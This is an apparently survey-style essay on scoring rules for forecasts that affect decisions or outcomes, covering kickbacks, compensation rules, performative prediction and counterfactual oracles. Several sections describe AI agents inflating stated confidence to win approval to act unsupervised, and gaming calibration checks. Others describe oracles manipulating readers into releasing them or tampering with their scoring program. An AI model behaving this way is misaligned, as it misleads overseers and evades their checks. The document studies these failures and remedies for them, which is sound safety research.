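Suppose the mayor pays a flat fee plus $100 times the Brier score. Let w be this accuracy weight of $100, and let b(r) be the bonus that the forecaster expects from her decision if it reports r. With a belief of p, it chooses r to maximize

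b(r) − w(r − p)²

The penalty for a slight exaggeration is tiny. Exaggerating by 0.01 costs one cent, and exaggerating by 0.001 costs a hundredth of a cent. If the bonus rises by 10 cents for each 0.01 added to the report, these exaggerations earn 10 cents and 1 cent, so some exaggeration always pays.

The same argument covers every strictly proper score with a smooth curve G. The slope of the expected score is G″(r)(p − r), where G″ is the curvature. This is zero at the honest report, so honesty can be optimal only if the slope of the bonus is also zero there. For honesty to be optimal at every belief, a smooth bonus must therefore be constant. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* proves this and traces it to classical work on scoring rules. A reward that depends only on the outcome, such as RLCR's reward for a correct answer, leaves honesty optimal. Unlike decision-focused losses, which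 fail to penalize some false forecasts, a bonus that depends on the report rewards them.

Setting the slope of the whole expression to zero gives the size of the shift:

r − p = b′(r)/(2w)

For example, suppose the mayor rents the hall with a probability equal to the reported chance of rain, and the kickback is $10. The slope of the bonus is 10, so the forecaster reports 10/200, or 0.05, more than it believes. If it believes the chance is 0.6, it reports 0.65, which lowers its expected accuracy payment by 25 cents and raises its expected kickback by 50 cents. Doubling the accuracy weight would halve the shift but not remove it.

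In this example the shift is the same for every belief up to 0.95, so a mayor who knew about the kickback could subtract 0.05 from each report. Usually the shift varies with the belief, because the bonus is steeper or the score more sharply curved at some probabilities than at others. For any smooth score, the shift is approximately b′(p)/(wG″(p)). The Brier score has a curvature of 2 everywhere, while the logarithmic score's curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a belief of one half and about 21 at 0.95. With the same weight and kickback, a forecaster paid by the logarithmic score would exaggerate by about 0.023 at a belief of 0.6, but by only 0.004 at 0.95.

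### A bonus that starts at a threshold

A more typical mayor would rent the hall whenever the reported chance of rain reached some threshold, say 0.8. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.6 then gains nothing from a small exaggeration. Reporting exactly 0.8 is the cheapest way to get the hall rented, and it costs the forecaster 0.2² = 0.04 times the accuracy weight, or $4. The forecaster therefore inflates its report if the kickback is more than $4.

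| Belief | Cost of reporting 0.8, Brier score | Cost of reporting 0.8, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.028 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.105 |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.382 |

Reporting 0.8 with a belief of 0.6 worsens the expected score more under the logarithmic score than under the Brier score, partly because the two scores use different scales. Doubling the Brier score gives them the same curvature at one half, and the lie then worsens the expected score by 0.08 under the Brier score and 0.105 under the logarithmic score. Under both, this penalty approaches zero as the belief approaches the threshold, so even a very small kickback leads some forecasters to misreport. With a $5 kickback and the undoubled Brier score weighted at $100, everyone with a belief between about 0.58 and 0.8 reports exactly 0.8. Raising the weight to $400 would halve the width of that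 range.

The mayor could keep her threshold secret. Boutilier points out that this generally weakens the incentive to misreport but does not remove it. Suppose the kickback is $5 and the forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9. A forecaster with a belief of 0.6 now does best to be honest, because an inflated report might still fall below the threshold. But one with a belief of 0.7 reports 0.825, and one with a belief of 0.85 reports 0.9 to be sure of reaching the threshold. The last forecaster would have been honest if the threshold were known to be 0.8.

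Boutilier also suggests that the principal could restore honesty by choosing partly at random, if the score is curved sharply enough. With a smooth score, this can only reduce how far the report shifts, because the bonus still changes with the report.

### AI agents that need approval to act

Some AI agents must state their confidence before they may act. Suppose a coding agent can change a program on its own if it reports at least an 80 per cent chance that the change will work, and otherwise must wait for a person. If its training rewards both accurate confidence and the tasks it is allowed to carry out, permission to act serves as the kickback.

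*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, which Lauri Lovén and four co-authors released in May 2026, proves that such an agent cannot have three properties at once. Helpfulness means choosing the most valuable action on every task, calibration means reporting the true chance of success on every task, and autonomy means always getting approval. The proof needs only some tasks on which the most valuable action is too risky to pass the threshold. If that action has a 60 per cent chance of success, a helpful and calibrated agent chooses it, reports 0.6 and does not get approval. The agent has to give something up:

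| Property given up | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Reports 0.6 and waits for a person |
| Calibration | Reports 0.8 and goes ahead |
| Helpfulness | Makes a smaller change that has a 90 per cent chance of working, and reports 0.9 |

This impossibility follows almost directly from the definitions, and a principal who sets a threshold presumably does not want full autonomy. The incentive to inflate matters more in practice. If the agent always picks the most valuable action and the Brier score measures its accuracy, the agent gives up calibration on this task once the reward for approval exceeds 0.04 times the accuracy weight.

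A model can learn this in training without working it out. If its reports vary at random around 0.6, those that reach 0.8 win approval, and training makes them more likely. The paper proves that training pushes an honest report upwards under the Brier score if the random variation is symmetric, unbounded and of a regular shape, such as a bell curve. But real confidence reports lie between 0 and 1, and in one of the paper's examples, cutting off the variation at those limits makes training push an honest report downwards.

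### Detecting inflated confidence

The principal can compare the agent's reports with how often it succeeds, but small exaggerations take a long time to detect. To tell a true success rate of 0.8 from one of 0.6, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way, the test in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* needs about 150 tasks. To tell 0.8 from 0.78, it needs about 15,000. The number of tasks grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, and the paper proves that no test can improve on this scaling unless the reports are close to 0 or 1. A false claim of certain success is easier to expose, because a single failure disproves it.

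An agent can also pass an ordinary calibration check by giving the same report for tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of its tasks have a 65 per cent chance of success and half have a 95 per cent chance, and it reports 0.8 for all of them. It succeeds on 80 per cent of the tasks, so it appears perfectly calibrated. But every task is approved, including the risky ones the threshold was meant to screen out. The Brier score discourages this, because lowering a report from 0.95 to 0.8 worsens the agent's expected score by 0.0225 and gains no extra approvals. An agent judged only on its calibration record would lose nothing. To detect this, the principal needs a separate estimate of the agent's chance of success on each task, which she might get by having the agent attempt the task many times.

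### An experiment with 540 configurations

Lovén and co-authors tested their predictions on the small model Qwen-2.5-7B by selecting among its answers instead of training it. The 100 tasks were 40 arithmetic problems, 30 factual questions and 30 short programs. For each task, the model produced up to 32 answers, and a program picked the one with the highest combined payoff. This payoff was a Brier score based on whether the answer was right, plus a bonus if its confidence reached a threshold. They tested all 540 combinations of six numbers of candidate answers, six bonus sizes, three thresholds and five random seeds.

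The confidence was the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to each token, or fragment of text, in its answer. An earlier run used confidence figures that the model wrote out instead, but these were 100 per cent for 93 per cent of the selected answers and 95 per cent for the rest, whether or not the answers were right, so there was too little variation to analyse.

The table gives the main results for a threshold of 0.7 and 32 candidate answers. "Hard" tasks are the 72 on which the model's success rate in 20 separate attempts was below 0.7. Effect sizes are in standard deviations.

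| Prediction | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Without a bonus, selection makes confidence more accurate | Mean squared error 50% lower than with a single answer | 1.31 |
| A bonus makes confidence less accurate | Error 41% higher with a bonus of four times the accuracy weight than with none | 1.10 |
| A larger bonus brings more inflation on hard tasks | Inflation rose with the bonus, then levelled off | not given |
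| Confidence on hard tasks clusters just above the threshold | 66% of selected answers within 0.1 above it, against 19% without selection | not given |
| Inflation is concentrated on hard tasks | 59 times as large as on other tasks | 5.35 |

The largest effect is the weakest evidence about the bonus. Lovén and co-authors caution that calculating it answer by answer instead of task by task exaggerates it, and that inflation on the easier tasks is close to zero by construction. The effect was even larger, at 6.47, when they picked answers at random, because the model is overconfident on hard tasks anyway. The other four effects disappeared with random picking, so they come from selecting on the payoff.

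All five results held for two other small open models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, although the trend with bonus size was weaker. Lovén and co-authors revised two of the five tests from their original plan and disclose both versions.

In the experiment, selecting for accuracy plus a confidence bonus produced inflated confidence, a result the payoff nearly guarantees. Whether a model trained on such a payoff would learn to inflate its confidence has not been tested.

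### Raising the threshold

A principal who knows the size of the bonus can allow for it. Suppose the mayor wants to rent the hall whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.6, and the kickback is $4, or 0.04 times the accuracy weight. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, show that she should require a report of at least 0.8. Forecasters with beliefs from 0.6 to 0.8 then report 0.8. Those with higher beliefs report honestly, and so do those with beliefs below 0.6, because the lie would cost them more than the kickback. The mayor always makes the right decision, even though some reports are false.

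Under the logarithmic score, the required report would be 0.731, because that score penalizes a lie of a given size more heavily. Neither figure depends on how common each belief is. Under the Brier score, the mayor can also replace the sharp cut-off with a probability of renting the hall that rises in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.7 to 1 at 0.8. Any gentler rise would lead to some wrong decisions.

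The method fails if she misjudges the kickback. If it is really $9, every forecaster with a belief above 0.5 will get the hall rented. If it is more than $16, no threshold works under the Brier score, because a forecaster with a belief of 0.6 loses only $16 by claiming that rain is certain. She could then respond to a report of 1 by renting the hall only some of the time. With a kickback of $32, renting it half the time would deter everyone with a belief below 0.6, but she would also fail to rent it half the times she should. Under the logarithmic score, some threshold works for any kickback, because a false claim of certainty has an infinite expected penalty.

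The reports are still inflated, which matters if anyone else uses them. Lovén and Tarkoma mention a clinician who reads a triage score and an insurer who prices a risk from a reported probability, and the threshold would not protect either of them.

### Compensating the forecaster for its lost benefit

To make the reports themselves honest, the principal can cancel the bonus. Boutilier's compensation rule pays

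proper score − the forecaster's benefit from the decision

If the kickback is $5, the mayor deducts $5 from the forecaster's pay whenever she rents the hall. The deduction and the kickback cancel, leaving the forecaster with the proper score, so he does best by being honest. Boutilier proves that a payment makes honesty optimal only if it equals some proper score minus the kickback. The mayor can keep her threshold secret, as long as the forecaster trusts her to deduct the right amount for whatever she decides.

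The forecaster also has to be willing to take part. Since the Brier score is never above zero, the mayor has to add a flat fee. With a fee of $25, an honest forecaster never expects to owe her money. But a forecaster who thinks the mayor will rent the hall anyway could stay silent and still collect the $5. A fee of $30 removes that temptation. Compensation costs less when the forecaster has little at stake, or when its interests match the principal's, as they do if it holds shares in her utility.

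The main difficulty is that the principal has to know the forecaster's preferences. Suppose the mayor knows only that the kickback is between $3 and $7, and deducts $5. If the kickback is $7, forecasters with beliefs between about 0.66 and 0.8 still report 0.8. If it is $3, she deducts too much, and forecasters with beliefs between 0.8 and about 0.94 report just under 0.8 to avoid the deduction. Boutilier proves general limits on how far such reports can be from the forecaster's beliefs and how much they can harm the principal. If the mayor is indifferent between the park and the hall at 0.8, the misreports that change her decision come from forecasters with beliefs near 0.8, where the wrong choice is only slightly worse for her than the right one. She can reduce the harm further by using a score that is most sharply curved around 0.8.

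Boutilier argues that principals usually have at least a rough idea of these interests; for example, a strategy chief knows roughly what a division head would gain from a new project. Markets are harder to handle, because each trader's forecast can change the decision and each trader may need compensation. The subsidy appears to grow in proportion to the number of traders. However, Boutilier cites a result by Hanson and Oprea that traders with outside interests who try to manipulate a prediction market can make it more accurate, because their attempts give others a reason to take part.

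When an AI agent carries out the task itself, compensation can remove its incentive to succeed. Suppose the agent earns a reward only when it acts and succeeds. If the developer deducts that whole reward, only the Brier score is left, and it favours actions that are sure to fail over actions that might succeed. This problem does not arise in Boutilier's proof because the weather forecaster cannot affect whether it rains.

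### Separating the report from the reward

A developer can instead let one model act and have another, a critic, report the chance of success. The actor is rewarded for completed tasks and the critic only for accuracy, so the critic gains nothing from approval. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* shows that the critic's best report is honest if it has as much information as the actor about the chance of success. The actor doesn't get approval for tasks whose chance of success is below the threshold, so nobody does them unless a person takes over. In the paper's other remedy, the developer hands those tasks to a trusted delegate and has an outside verifier enforce honest reports. That remedy assumes honest reporting, because the reward doesn't produce it.

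Small errors by the critic do more damage to screening than to its score. An error of 0.05 lowers its expected Brier score by only 0.0025, but it can let a task with a 76 per cent chance of success pass a threshold of 0.8. A critic may also be much worse calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task, as Damani and colleagues' separate classifier was. The actor still gains from approval, so further training could teach it to choose actions that the critic overrates, such as code that looks correct but fails when run.

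## Forecasts that change the outcome, and oracles scored only when unread

A forecaster with no stake in any decision can still gain by misreporting if people's reactions to its forecast change the outcome. Suppose a newspaper announces that a bank will probably suffer a run. Some readers withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. Researchers call a forecast that influences its own outcome performative. Because the usual scores reward predictability as well as accuracy, the forecaster may score best by publishing whatever makes the outcome easiest to predict. A principal can prevent this by scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads, but those forecasts then predict what happens when nobody reads them.

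### Forecasts that come true once published

When a forecast affects the event, the forecaster has a separate belief for each report it might publish, instead of a single belief p. If it reports r, it gives the event probability f(r). A report is a fixed point if f(r) = r, meaning the forecaster expects it to be accurate once published, and it expects any other report to be wrong.

Sometimes no fixed point exists. In Boeken and colleagues' simplified epidemic, where a forecast above one half triggers distancing, f(r) is 1 for reports up to one half and 0 for higher reports, so it never equals r. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such feedback makes accurate public forecasts of the economy generally impossible. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, replied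 in 1954 by showing that a fixed point exists if f is continuous. For a yes-or-no event, the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal line f(r) = r and ends on or below it, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A continuous graph must therefore meet the line somewhere, whereas f in the epidemic jumps across it at one half.

A forecaster can partly get around such jumps by randomizing. In the epidemic, it could publish 50 per cent half the time and 51 per cent the other half. Many people are infected after each forecast of 50 and few after each forecast of 51, so the forecaster looks almost perfectly calibrated to readers who treat the two numbers alike. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn randomized forecasts that pass a wide range of calibration tests, however abruptly people react.

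Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be as inaccurate as possible. Suppose an event always follows a forecast above 50 per cent, never follows one below it, and follows a forecast of exactly 50 per cent half the time. Always forecasting 50 per cent is calibrated, but it gives an average squared error of 0.25, the worst of any constant forecast. Always forecasting 100 per cent would give an error of zero. Perdomo treats this as a reason to ask for more than calibration. But a principal who doesn't want the forecaster to steer events should worry about the perfect score, because the forecaster can get it only by making the event certain.

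### Why the best report is usually false

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the bank run as an example. They suppose that a report of r leads to a run with probability

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

which has three fixed points. The expected Brier scores are:

| Reported chance of a run | Actual chance after the report | Expected score |
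|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.09 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

The forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain, even though the announcement makes a run only about 95 per cent likely. Even if it could publish only honest forecasts, it would never choose 60 per cent, and it would be indifferent between leaving the bank with a 10 per cent chance of a run and leaving it with a 90 per cent chance.

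The slope of the expected score explains why honesty fails. If G is the convex curve behind the score, the slope is

G″(r)(f(r) − r) + f′(r)G′(r)

At a fixed point the first term is zero, so a tiny misreport there barely reduces accuracy. The second term is the gain from making the event more predictable, and it acts like the slope of the kickback that the mayor's weather forecaster received. A fixed point between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if the second term is zero too. This requires either that the forecast has no influence at that point or that G is flat there, and under the Brier score G is flat only at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, an optimal report between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fixed point.

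For example, suppose a report of 0.7 would be accurate, and every 0.1 added to the report adds 0.025 to the real chance. The forecaster's best report is then 0.8, which raises the real chance to 0.725 and the expected score from −0.21 to −0.205. If the influence is twice as strong, the best report is 1, the real chance is 0.85 and the expected score is −0.15.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calls this kind of influence "drift", because the real chance moves towards the report. In Chan's other model, "reversion", extreme reports push the chance towards 0.5, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. Chan proves that in both models, no strictly proper score makes it optimal to report the chance the event would have had without the forecast, unless that chance is 0, 0.5 or 1. Under drift, the forecaster exaggerates towards 0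 or 1, while in Chan's numerical results for reversion it reports closer to 0.5.

### How large the errors can be

Setting the slope to zero gives the error of any optimal report between 0 and 1:

r − f(r) = f′(r)G′(r)/G″(r)

Under the Brier score, the error equals the strength of the influence, f′(r), times the distance from the report to one half. If each 0.1 added to the report changes the real chance by at most 0.02, the error is at most 0.1 under the Brier score and at most about 0.045 under the logarithmic score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for any number of outcomes. In their simulations with two outcomes and linear influence, the worst errors reached the bound whenever the influence was no more than one half. With stronger influence, the worst errors shrank because the real chance followed the report closely.

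The formula suggests reducing the error by choosing a score whose curve bends sharply compared with its slope. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that an exponential curve can make the error as small as the principal likes. Suppose the influence is at most 0.5 and she wants reports to be within 0.01 of the truth. The curve e^(50r) achieves this, because G′/G″ is 1/50 everywhere. But a small misreport then lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,000 times as much when the real chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A person would have little reason to take care over the low-stakes forecasts, and a model trained with this score might predict them badly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such tight bounds has stakes that vary exponentially.

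With three or more outcomes, even this impractical remedy fails. When there are only two, a forecaster can misreport only by giving one of them too high or too low a probability. With more outcomes, it can shift its report in other directions, including some in which the score penalizes errors weakly, and it improves its score if readers react to the shift in a way that makes the outcome more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper score can rule this out, and that when the forecast's influence is small, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to that influence.

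They also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes under the Brier score, with randomly generated linear influence. In the 948 runs that finished, the average error was 0.100, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps between reported and real probabilities. A quarter of the runs had errors above 0.138. The best reports were further from the fixed point than from the real probabilities, by 0.152 on average. The simulated worlds are artificial, and nobody knows how closely real reactions to forecasts resemble them.

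### Rewarding the forecaster for being right once published

Chan's remedy is to pay the forecaster a flat fee and fine it if an audit finds a misreport. The audit is more likely to catch a report the further it is from the probability the event would have had without the forecast. Since the fee is constant, the forecaster can influence only its expected fine, which is zero for an honest report.

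Adding audits to a Brier score is less effective. In the example where the best report was 0.8 instead of 0.7, suppose the chance of a fine is the squared distance between the report and 0.7. A fine of 1 lowers the best report to about 0.73, and a fine of 4.5 lowers it to 0.71. No fine brings it down to 0.7.

Audits suit forecasters that leave evidence of what they believed, such as a financial institution whose documents a court can demand. But Chan acknowledges that the model assumes some knowledge of the true probability, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. The audit also rewards a report of what would have happened without the forecast, and that report may not be a fixed point. In Chan's reversion model, for example, publishing an honest forecast of 80 per cent lowers the real chance to about 69 per cent.

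Boeken and colleagues' method of scoring only the forecaster's error rewards fixed points. Suppose two similar districts read the same turnout forecast, r, and their results, y₁ and y₂, are independent. The penalty (y₁ − r)(y₂ − r) then averages (f(r) − r)², where f(r) is the expected turnout given that forecast. This average is zero at every fixed point and positive elsewhere, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer one fixed point to another.

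A developer can also train a model to reach a fixed point by repeatedly fitting it to the outcomes that followed its previous forecasts, while treating those outcomes as given. If the last report was r, the next one is f(r). In the bank example, starting below 60 per cent leads to a forecast of 10 per cent, and starting above 60 per cent leads to a forecast of 90 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than maximizing the score, because the model doesn't select a fixed point to serve a goal. But an arbitrary starting point can still determine whether the bank survives.

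In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to keep the effects of published predictions out of training. Their predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers never use what happens after it answers as a training signal. It may still predict how people will react to its answers. Separate, auditable software decides which answers to release. Their proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor assumes that such predictors are rare among those that training could produce. They set out requirements for the system rather than a finished design.

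### Forecasting the outcome of each response

Forecasts often change outcomes only by changing what somebody does. A conditional forecast can then be correct even when no single forecast can, as in the epidemic example. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures under several air pollution scenarios.

Boeken and colleagues give two conditions for this. Every causal path from the forecast to the outcome must run through the actions the forecast is conditional on, and no hidden factor may influence both the actions and the outcome. If we know only which variables can influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only under these conditions. Suppose a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home before the officials decide anything. The chance of many infections without distancing then depends on the forecast again, and the forecaster has to condition on the public's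 behaviour as well. Where that is too difficult, a short forecast horizon can help. One study of Covid-19 in Germany and Poland used forecasts over periods too brief for new policies to have much effect.

Boeken and colleagues show that when the conditions do hold and every action has some chance of being taken, a model that can represent the truth becomes correct after one round of fitting, given enough data. Further rounds leave it unchanged. But a forecaster that chooses its reports to maximize an ordinary score can still gain by steering people towards predictable actions. To remove that incentive, the score must not depend on how anyone responds to the forecast.

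### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed a system with this property in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They use "oracle" to mean an AI system that can only answer questions. A very capable oracle could still manipulate people through its answers, so they make the worst-case assumption that at least one possible answer would persuade its users to release it.

Their counterfactual oracle gains nothing from such an answer. On rare, random occasions, an erasure event hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. In all other episodes, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads what it wrote. If F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is

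I × S(F, o)

where S is a proper score and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the probability of an erasure times the average score in erasures. Since nobody reads the answer in an erasure, it cannot affect F, and McCarthy's condition holds again. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The probability of an erasure only changes the size of the reward, as long as the oracle cannot influence that probability.

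The oracle can answer several questions in one episode, and its reward is then the sum of the scores. It can also name the most likely value of a quantity and give its probability. Then, as with payments for recommendations, the convex curve behind the score has to rise with the reported probability, so that the oracle gains nothing by naming an almost impossible value.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people did read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit was

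0.7 × unread profit + 0.6 × forecast

The network learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased, and its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the others. For a company that would make a profit of 6 if the forecast went unread, the trained network predicts 6. When that forecast is published, the company makes 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The forecast that would come true once published is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

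The experiment shows how the two kinds of forecast differ, but it does not test whether the design would restrain a manipulative system. The network received no feedback from published forecasts, so it could not learn to exploit its influence.

### When the unread answer is useful

The principal may want an answer that would be false once published. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that someone who asks about future dangers hopes that making the predictions will prevent them from coming true. A health minister who asks how many infections to expect wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the forecast, and could not use a self-fulfilling answer as a warning.

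By contrast, an investor choosing shares who reads the forecast of 6 and knows the formula can work out that the profit will be 7.8. But if everybody does this and acts on 7.8 instead, the profit will be 8.88.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because their answers assume that nobody reads them. Once people do, and the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer describes a world other than the actual one. Asking instead for a fixed point, a forecast that remains correct after people read it, often leaves the oracle with several to choose from. Heitzig imagines a start-up whose chance of success is 10, 80 or 90 per cent if the oracle forecasts that same number. An oracle that picks one of these forecasts is also deciding how likely the start-up is to succeed.

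Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to report the smallest set of values that meets two conditions. Whichever part of the set readers act on, the resulting probability must lie in the set, and every value in the set must result from readers acting on some part of it. Under a mild assumption about how people react, and if answers must be intervals, the set runs from the value that would occur if the oracle gave no answer to the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach. For the company with an unread profit of 6, that would be 6 to 10.5. The interval can omit fixed points that repeated questioning would never reach, so Heitzig also describes a larger version that includes them all.

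This removes the oracle's choice but still requires honest inputs. Somebody has to estimate how people would react to each possible answer, and Heitzig notes that it is difficult to elicit forecasts that are sets using proper scores. The counterfactual oracle has a simpler guarantee, because in every erasure the principal can compare a single number with what happened.

### What can go wrong with erasures

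If one answer in a hundred is erased, a model needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples, and each score has to wait for the outcome. Rare erasures also weaken the incentive to be honest, since at that rate misreporting a probability by 0.1 lowers the expected reward under the Brier score by only 0.0001. A larger reward for each erased answer can compensate, but the oracle still has a reason to lie if it has any outside interest in how people react to the other 99 answers.

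People must also accept having no answer when an erasure occurs. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if people respond by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may anticipate it. Suppose the second oracle is also counterfactual and predicts a profit of 6. People will usually read that answer, and the profit will then be 7.8, so the first oracle's best answer is close to 7.8 instead of 6. People are most tempted to ask again when the question is important, so the principal needs a firm rule against it.

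Finally, the scoring must resist manipulation. A program still processes the answers that people never read, and a capable oracle might write an answer that exploits a flaw in that program. It might also find a way to alter the source the program uses to check the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore assume a secure scoring system and restrict the oracle to questions that people can specify precisely in advance. People could ask it for a company's share price in three months, but not whether a policy will turn out to be wise.

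### Simulating the unread world

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) represent the counterfactual oracle with a twin network, a diagram that contains the actual world and a copy of it in which nobody reads the answer. The oracle gives its answer in the actual world, but its reward depends on how well the answer fits the copy. No path leads from the answer through the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make its prediction come true. The diagram does not show how anyone could find out what happens in the copy. Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures make this possible, because each one makes the actual world match the copy for a single episode.

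Holtman's version erases answers only in simulation. A learning system builds a model of the world from past observations, and the oracle chooses the answer that would be most accurate in a simulated world where people always see a blank screen. It then displays that answer in the real world, so people never lose an answer, and the oracle doesn't have to wait for rare scored episodes.

The drawback is that the learning system has to predict how people behave after seeing a blank screen, which never happens in the observations it learns from. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. This may work for routine questions, but people who expected a warning and saw a blank screen might react differently from people who had asked about something else. Real erasures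 would reveal such a difference, and Holtman describes them as a form of exploration. The problem of the second oracle remains, because the simulated people might also consult a second oracle.

### Testing every action by lottery

An erasure can test forecasts only about the actions people take during it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors try the treatment during an erasure. Suppose a hospital asks for a conditional forecast on treatments A and B, and always gives A when the forecast is hidden. The oracle then has a strict incentive to be honest about A but no incentive to be honest about B.

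The hospital can solve this by drawing the treatment from a lottery whose odds it fixes before it receives the forecast. Let ε be the probability of a lottery episode and q(a) the probability that the lottery selects action a, with every q(a) above zero. The oracle receives a strictly proper score for its forecast about the selected action in lottery episodes, and nothing in other episodes. Its expected reward is

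ε × Σ q(a) × (expected score of the forecast for action a)

where the sum runs over all the actions. The report cannot change ε or q(a), and in a lottery episode nobody reads the forecast, so it cannot change the results either. Each forecast appears in only one term, and that term is highest when the forecast is honest. The whole conditional forecast is therefore strictly proper. In all other episodes, the hospital can read the forecast and give the treatment that looks best.

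Fixing the odds in advance is what makes an ordinary score sufficient. If the report could influence them, the principal would need inverse-probability weighting.

Suppose the forecaster believes that A and B have success chances of 0.5 and 0.25. The hospital chooses between them by a lottery with equal odds in 2 per cent of cases, and multiplies the Brier score by 100. An honest forecaster expects −0.4375, and one who reports 0.2 for A expects −0.5275. Both figures are the same as under inverse-probability weighting. The overall chance of success, 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.375 = 0.4975, is also the same as when the principal uses weighting and takes B 1 per cent of the time. But the payments vary more, because A's results count only in the lottery, whereas weighting also uses those from ordinary cases.

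In return, the principal has to promise less. In ordinary cases, she can use private information or change her mind about how to choose without affecting the forecaster's incentives. She has to carry out the draw honestly only in lottery episodes, and because the forecast is hidden then, she has less reason to override the draw. Like other random choices, the draw also makes the forecasts causal.

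The principal needs to hide the forecast during the lottery only if it can affect the result in some way other than through the choice of action, as when patients recover better because they have read an encouraging forecast. Even if she hides it, the forecast describes how well each treatment works for patients who haven't read it.

The hospital still cannot include a treatment in the lottery if it expects the treatment to harm patients, so the forecaster has no strict incentive to be honest about that treatment. But the forecaster doesn't gain by lying about it either, because influencing the hospital's ordinary choices doesn't improve its score. Adding treatments to the lottery also reduces the feedback on each one. With a 2 per cent lottery and equal odds, each of two treatments is tested on average once per 100 patients, while each of ten is tested once per 500.
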